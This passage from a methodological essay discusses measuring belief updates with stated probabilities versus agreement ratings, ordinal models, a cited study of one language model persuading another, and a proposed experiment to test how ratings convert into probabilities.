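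### Measuring updates with stated probabilities

Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, avoided having to interpret ratings by asking for probabilities and supplying evidence of known strength. In the first experiment, 990 Americans typed a number from 0 to 100 for how likely each of a series of statements was to be true. One statement was that inflation-adjusted median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012. Participants could win 10 cents per round under the crossover method.

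After participants first reported on each statement, a computer gave them four signals, each either "true" or "false", and they made a new report after each one. They knew that each signal had a three in four chance of being right. A "true" signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3, and a "false" signal a ratio of 1/3.

Hill then estimated two numbers, δ and β, in this equation:

log-odds after = δ × log-odds before + β × log of the likelihood ratio

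Both numbers are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. For political statements, β was 0.73, so people responded to signals about 73% as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. β was 1.06 when the signal agreed with a person's first opinion and 0.59 when it disagreed. People gave too little weight to signals that disagreed with their first opinion, but they still moved in the right direction, and on average both Democrats and Republicans ended closer to the truth.

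The other number, δ, was only 0.61, so people's reports also drifted toward 50% whatever the signal. This drift has a large effect on people who are already confident. When a signal agreed with the first opinion, δ was 0.52. Someone at 90% who receives such a signal should move to 96%, but Hill's estimates predict a report of about 91%. People's response to these signals was therefore close to Bayesian, but their final reports often weren't. Some of the drift may come from careless answers, since someone who types 95 by mistake in one round will probably type a more typical number in the next.

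A second experiment with 395 people produced a β of 0.70 for political statements and 0.85 for a statement about the length of a winter day in Qatar. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so people may be about as cautious when politics isn't involved as when it is.

The same equation would be hard to interpret if the numbers were agreement ratings. Suppose everyone follows Bayes' rule perfectly but avoids extreme ratings, so that each rating, divided by 100, has log-odds 0.73 times those of the person's credence. Someone with a credence of 0.90 gives a rating of 83. After she sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, her credence is 0.96 and her rating is 92. The equation gives a β of 0.73, and a researcher would conclude that she underreacts to evidence, even though she updated correctly and β is below 1 only because of how she uses the scale.

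Hill's results are less open to this objection because the question asked for a probability and participants earned money for accurate reports. But a pull toward the centre like the one Danz and colleagues found would also lower β. Some reports also weren't meant literally. Many participants changed their minds after reporting 0% or 100%, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow, and Hill had to replace these answers with 1% and 99% to calculate log-odds.

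### Ordinal models

Statisticians have a partial solution for ratings whose steps may be uneven. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", a common kind of agreement scale. Every article that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers with equal steps. The paper shows that this can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, and even reverse the order of two groups.

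For example, suppose everyone in one group answers 4 ("agree") on a five-point scale after a conversation, while in another group half answer 2 and half answer 5 ("strongly agree"). The averages are 4 and 3.5. But if the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" is three times as large as each of the other gaps, the 5 should count as 7. The second group's average is then 4.5, which is higher than the first group's.

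An *ordinal model* assumes that each person has a position on a hidden continuous scale and answers 4, for instance, if that position falls between two thresholds. The thresholds don't have to be equally spaced, and the model estimates them from the data together with the differences between groups. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models in R. Moore and colleagues used one to reanalyse the five-point ratings from 750 of Salvi and colleagues' debates.

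An ordinal model can make comparisons between groups more reliable, but it doesn't turn ratings into credences. No point on the model's hidden scale means "as likely true as false", and its estimates of the spacing between answers depend on the shape it assumes for the distribution of opinions. One common version reports results in log-odds, which are easy to misread. If the coefficient for the difference between two groups is 0.41, one group's odds of answering above any given step are 1.5 times the other's. These are the odds of giving a particular range of answers, and they can rise without anyone coming to think the proposition more likely.

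The format of a question can affect results even when researchers compare two ways of asking about a stance. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one language model try to persuade another on moral and safety questions. They asked the second model both to choose a side and to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. This table shows which methods of persuasion worked best:

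| Model being persuaded | Most changes of side | Largest average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Information (72.7%) | Appeals to values (35.6 points) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Empathy (29.3%) | Information (19.6 points) |

Some of the differences between methods are small and could be due to chance. But for GPT-5, information was the best of the five methods by one measure and the second worst by the other.

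Research on people has had similar problems. Gerber and Green discuss a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and both sides said their views had hardened. In 1993, another team measured people's opinions before and after they read such evidence, instead of asking them how their views had changed, and found no support for the idea that the two sides had moved apart.

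### A study to test the conversion

A study could test the conversion directly by asking people for both ratings and probabilities. The main statements would have to turn out true or false so that researchers could pay participants for accurate probabilities. The study might use 40 claims about politics, health and technology that can be checked within a few weeks. Researchers could also include some typical loose statements, such as the one about social media and stupidity, and pair each with a checkable statement. The pairs would show how much worse a conversion works when the rating and the probability concern different propositions.

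The researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would give only agreement ratings, using the same wording and slider as earlier persuasion experiments. The second would give only probabilities, using the crossover list, with payment for one report chosen at random. The third would give both, in random order. The first two groups are necessary because someone who has just answered 70 for agreement may answer 70 for the probability to seem consistent, which would make the conversion look more accurate than it is.

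Within each group, some people would then have a neutral chat. Others would receive signals of known strength, like Hill's. The rest would talk to a chatbot that makes an emotional case but offers no new evidence. Everyone would answer the same questions again afterward.

The emotional conversation is the hardest test because it might change how people use the agreement scale. Suppose people who rate a claim at 60 before the conversation give it an average probability of 60%, and people who rate it at 75 afterwards also give it an average of 60%. The chatbot offered no evidence, and average credence hasn't changed. Yet dividing the ratings by 100 would imply that a typical person who moved from 60 to 75 had responded to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

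Detecting such a shift takes a fairly large sample. If the probabilities people give at a given rating have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing two groups of 1,000 people who chose that rating would usually reveal a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

Each participant in the third group should judge about 20 claims, so that the researchers can estimate how that person uses the rating scale. They could fit an order-preserving curve to half of each person's answers, use it to predict the probabilities in the other half, and compare its errors with those from simply dividing the ratings by 100. They should measure the errors in log-odds rather than percentage points.

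A curve that predicts single probabilities well may still be too inaccurate for measuring change, because a change is calculated from two estimates and their errors can add up. If each converted log-odds has a typical error of 0.5, and the two errors are independent, the change in log-odds has a typical error of about 0.7. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should change someone's log-odds by 0.69, so researchers couldn't tell whether a particular person had responded to it correctly or ignored it. They could still estimate a group's average response.

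The study could also compare the two Bayesian models. For a few ratings of people or institutions, such as how honest a mayor is, the researchers would ask participants how sure they were of their ratings and then show everyone the same moderately favourable report. If ratings behave like best estimates, participants who started well above the report's value should lower their ratings, those below it should raise them, and the least sure should change theirs most.

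If the curve relating ratings to probabilities stays the same after every kind of conversation, researchers could use it to reanalyse older experiments with similar claims and the same slider. If it changes after emotional conversations, they couldn't safely convert before-and-after ratings from studies where the persuader might have appealed to emotion. New experiments could then include their own check by asking a random tenth of participants for both a probability and a rating, before and after the conversation.
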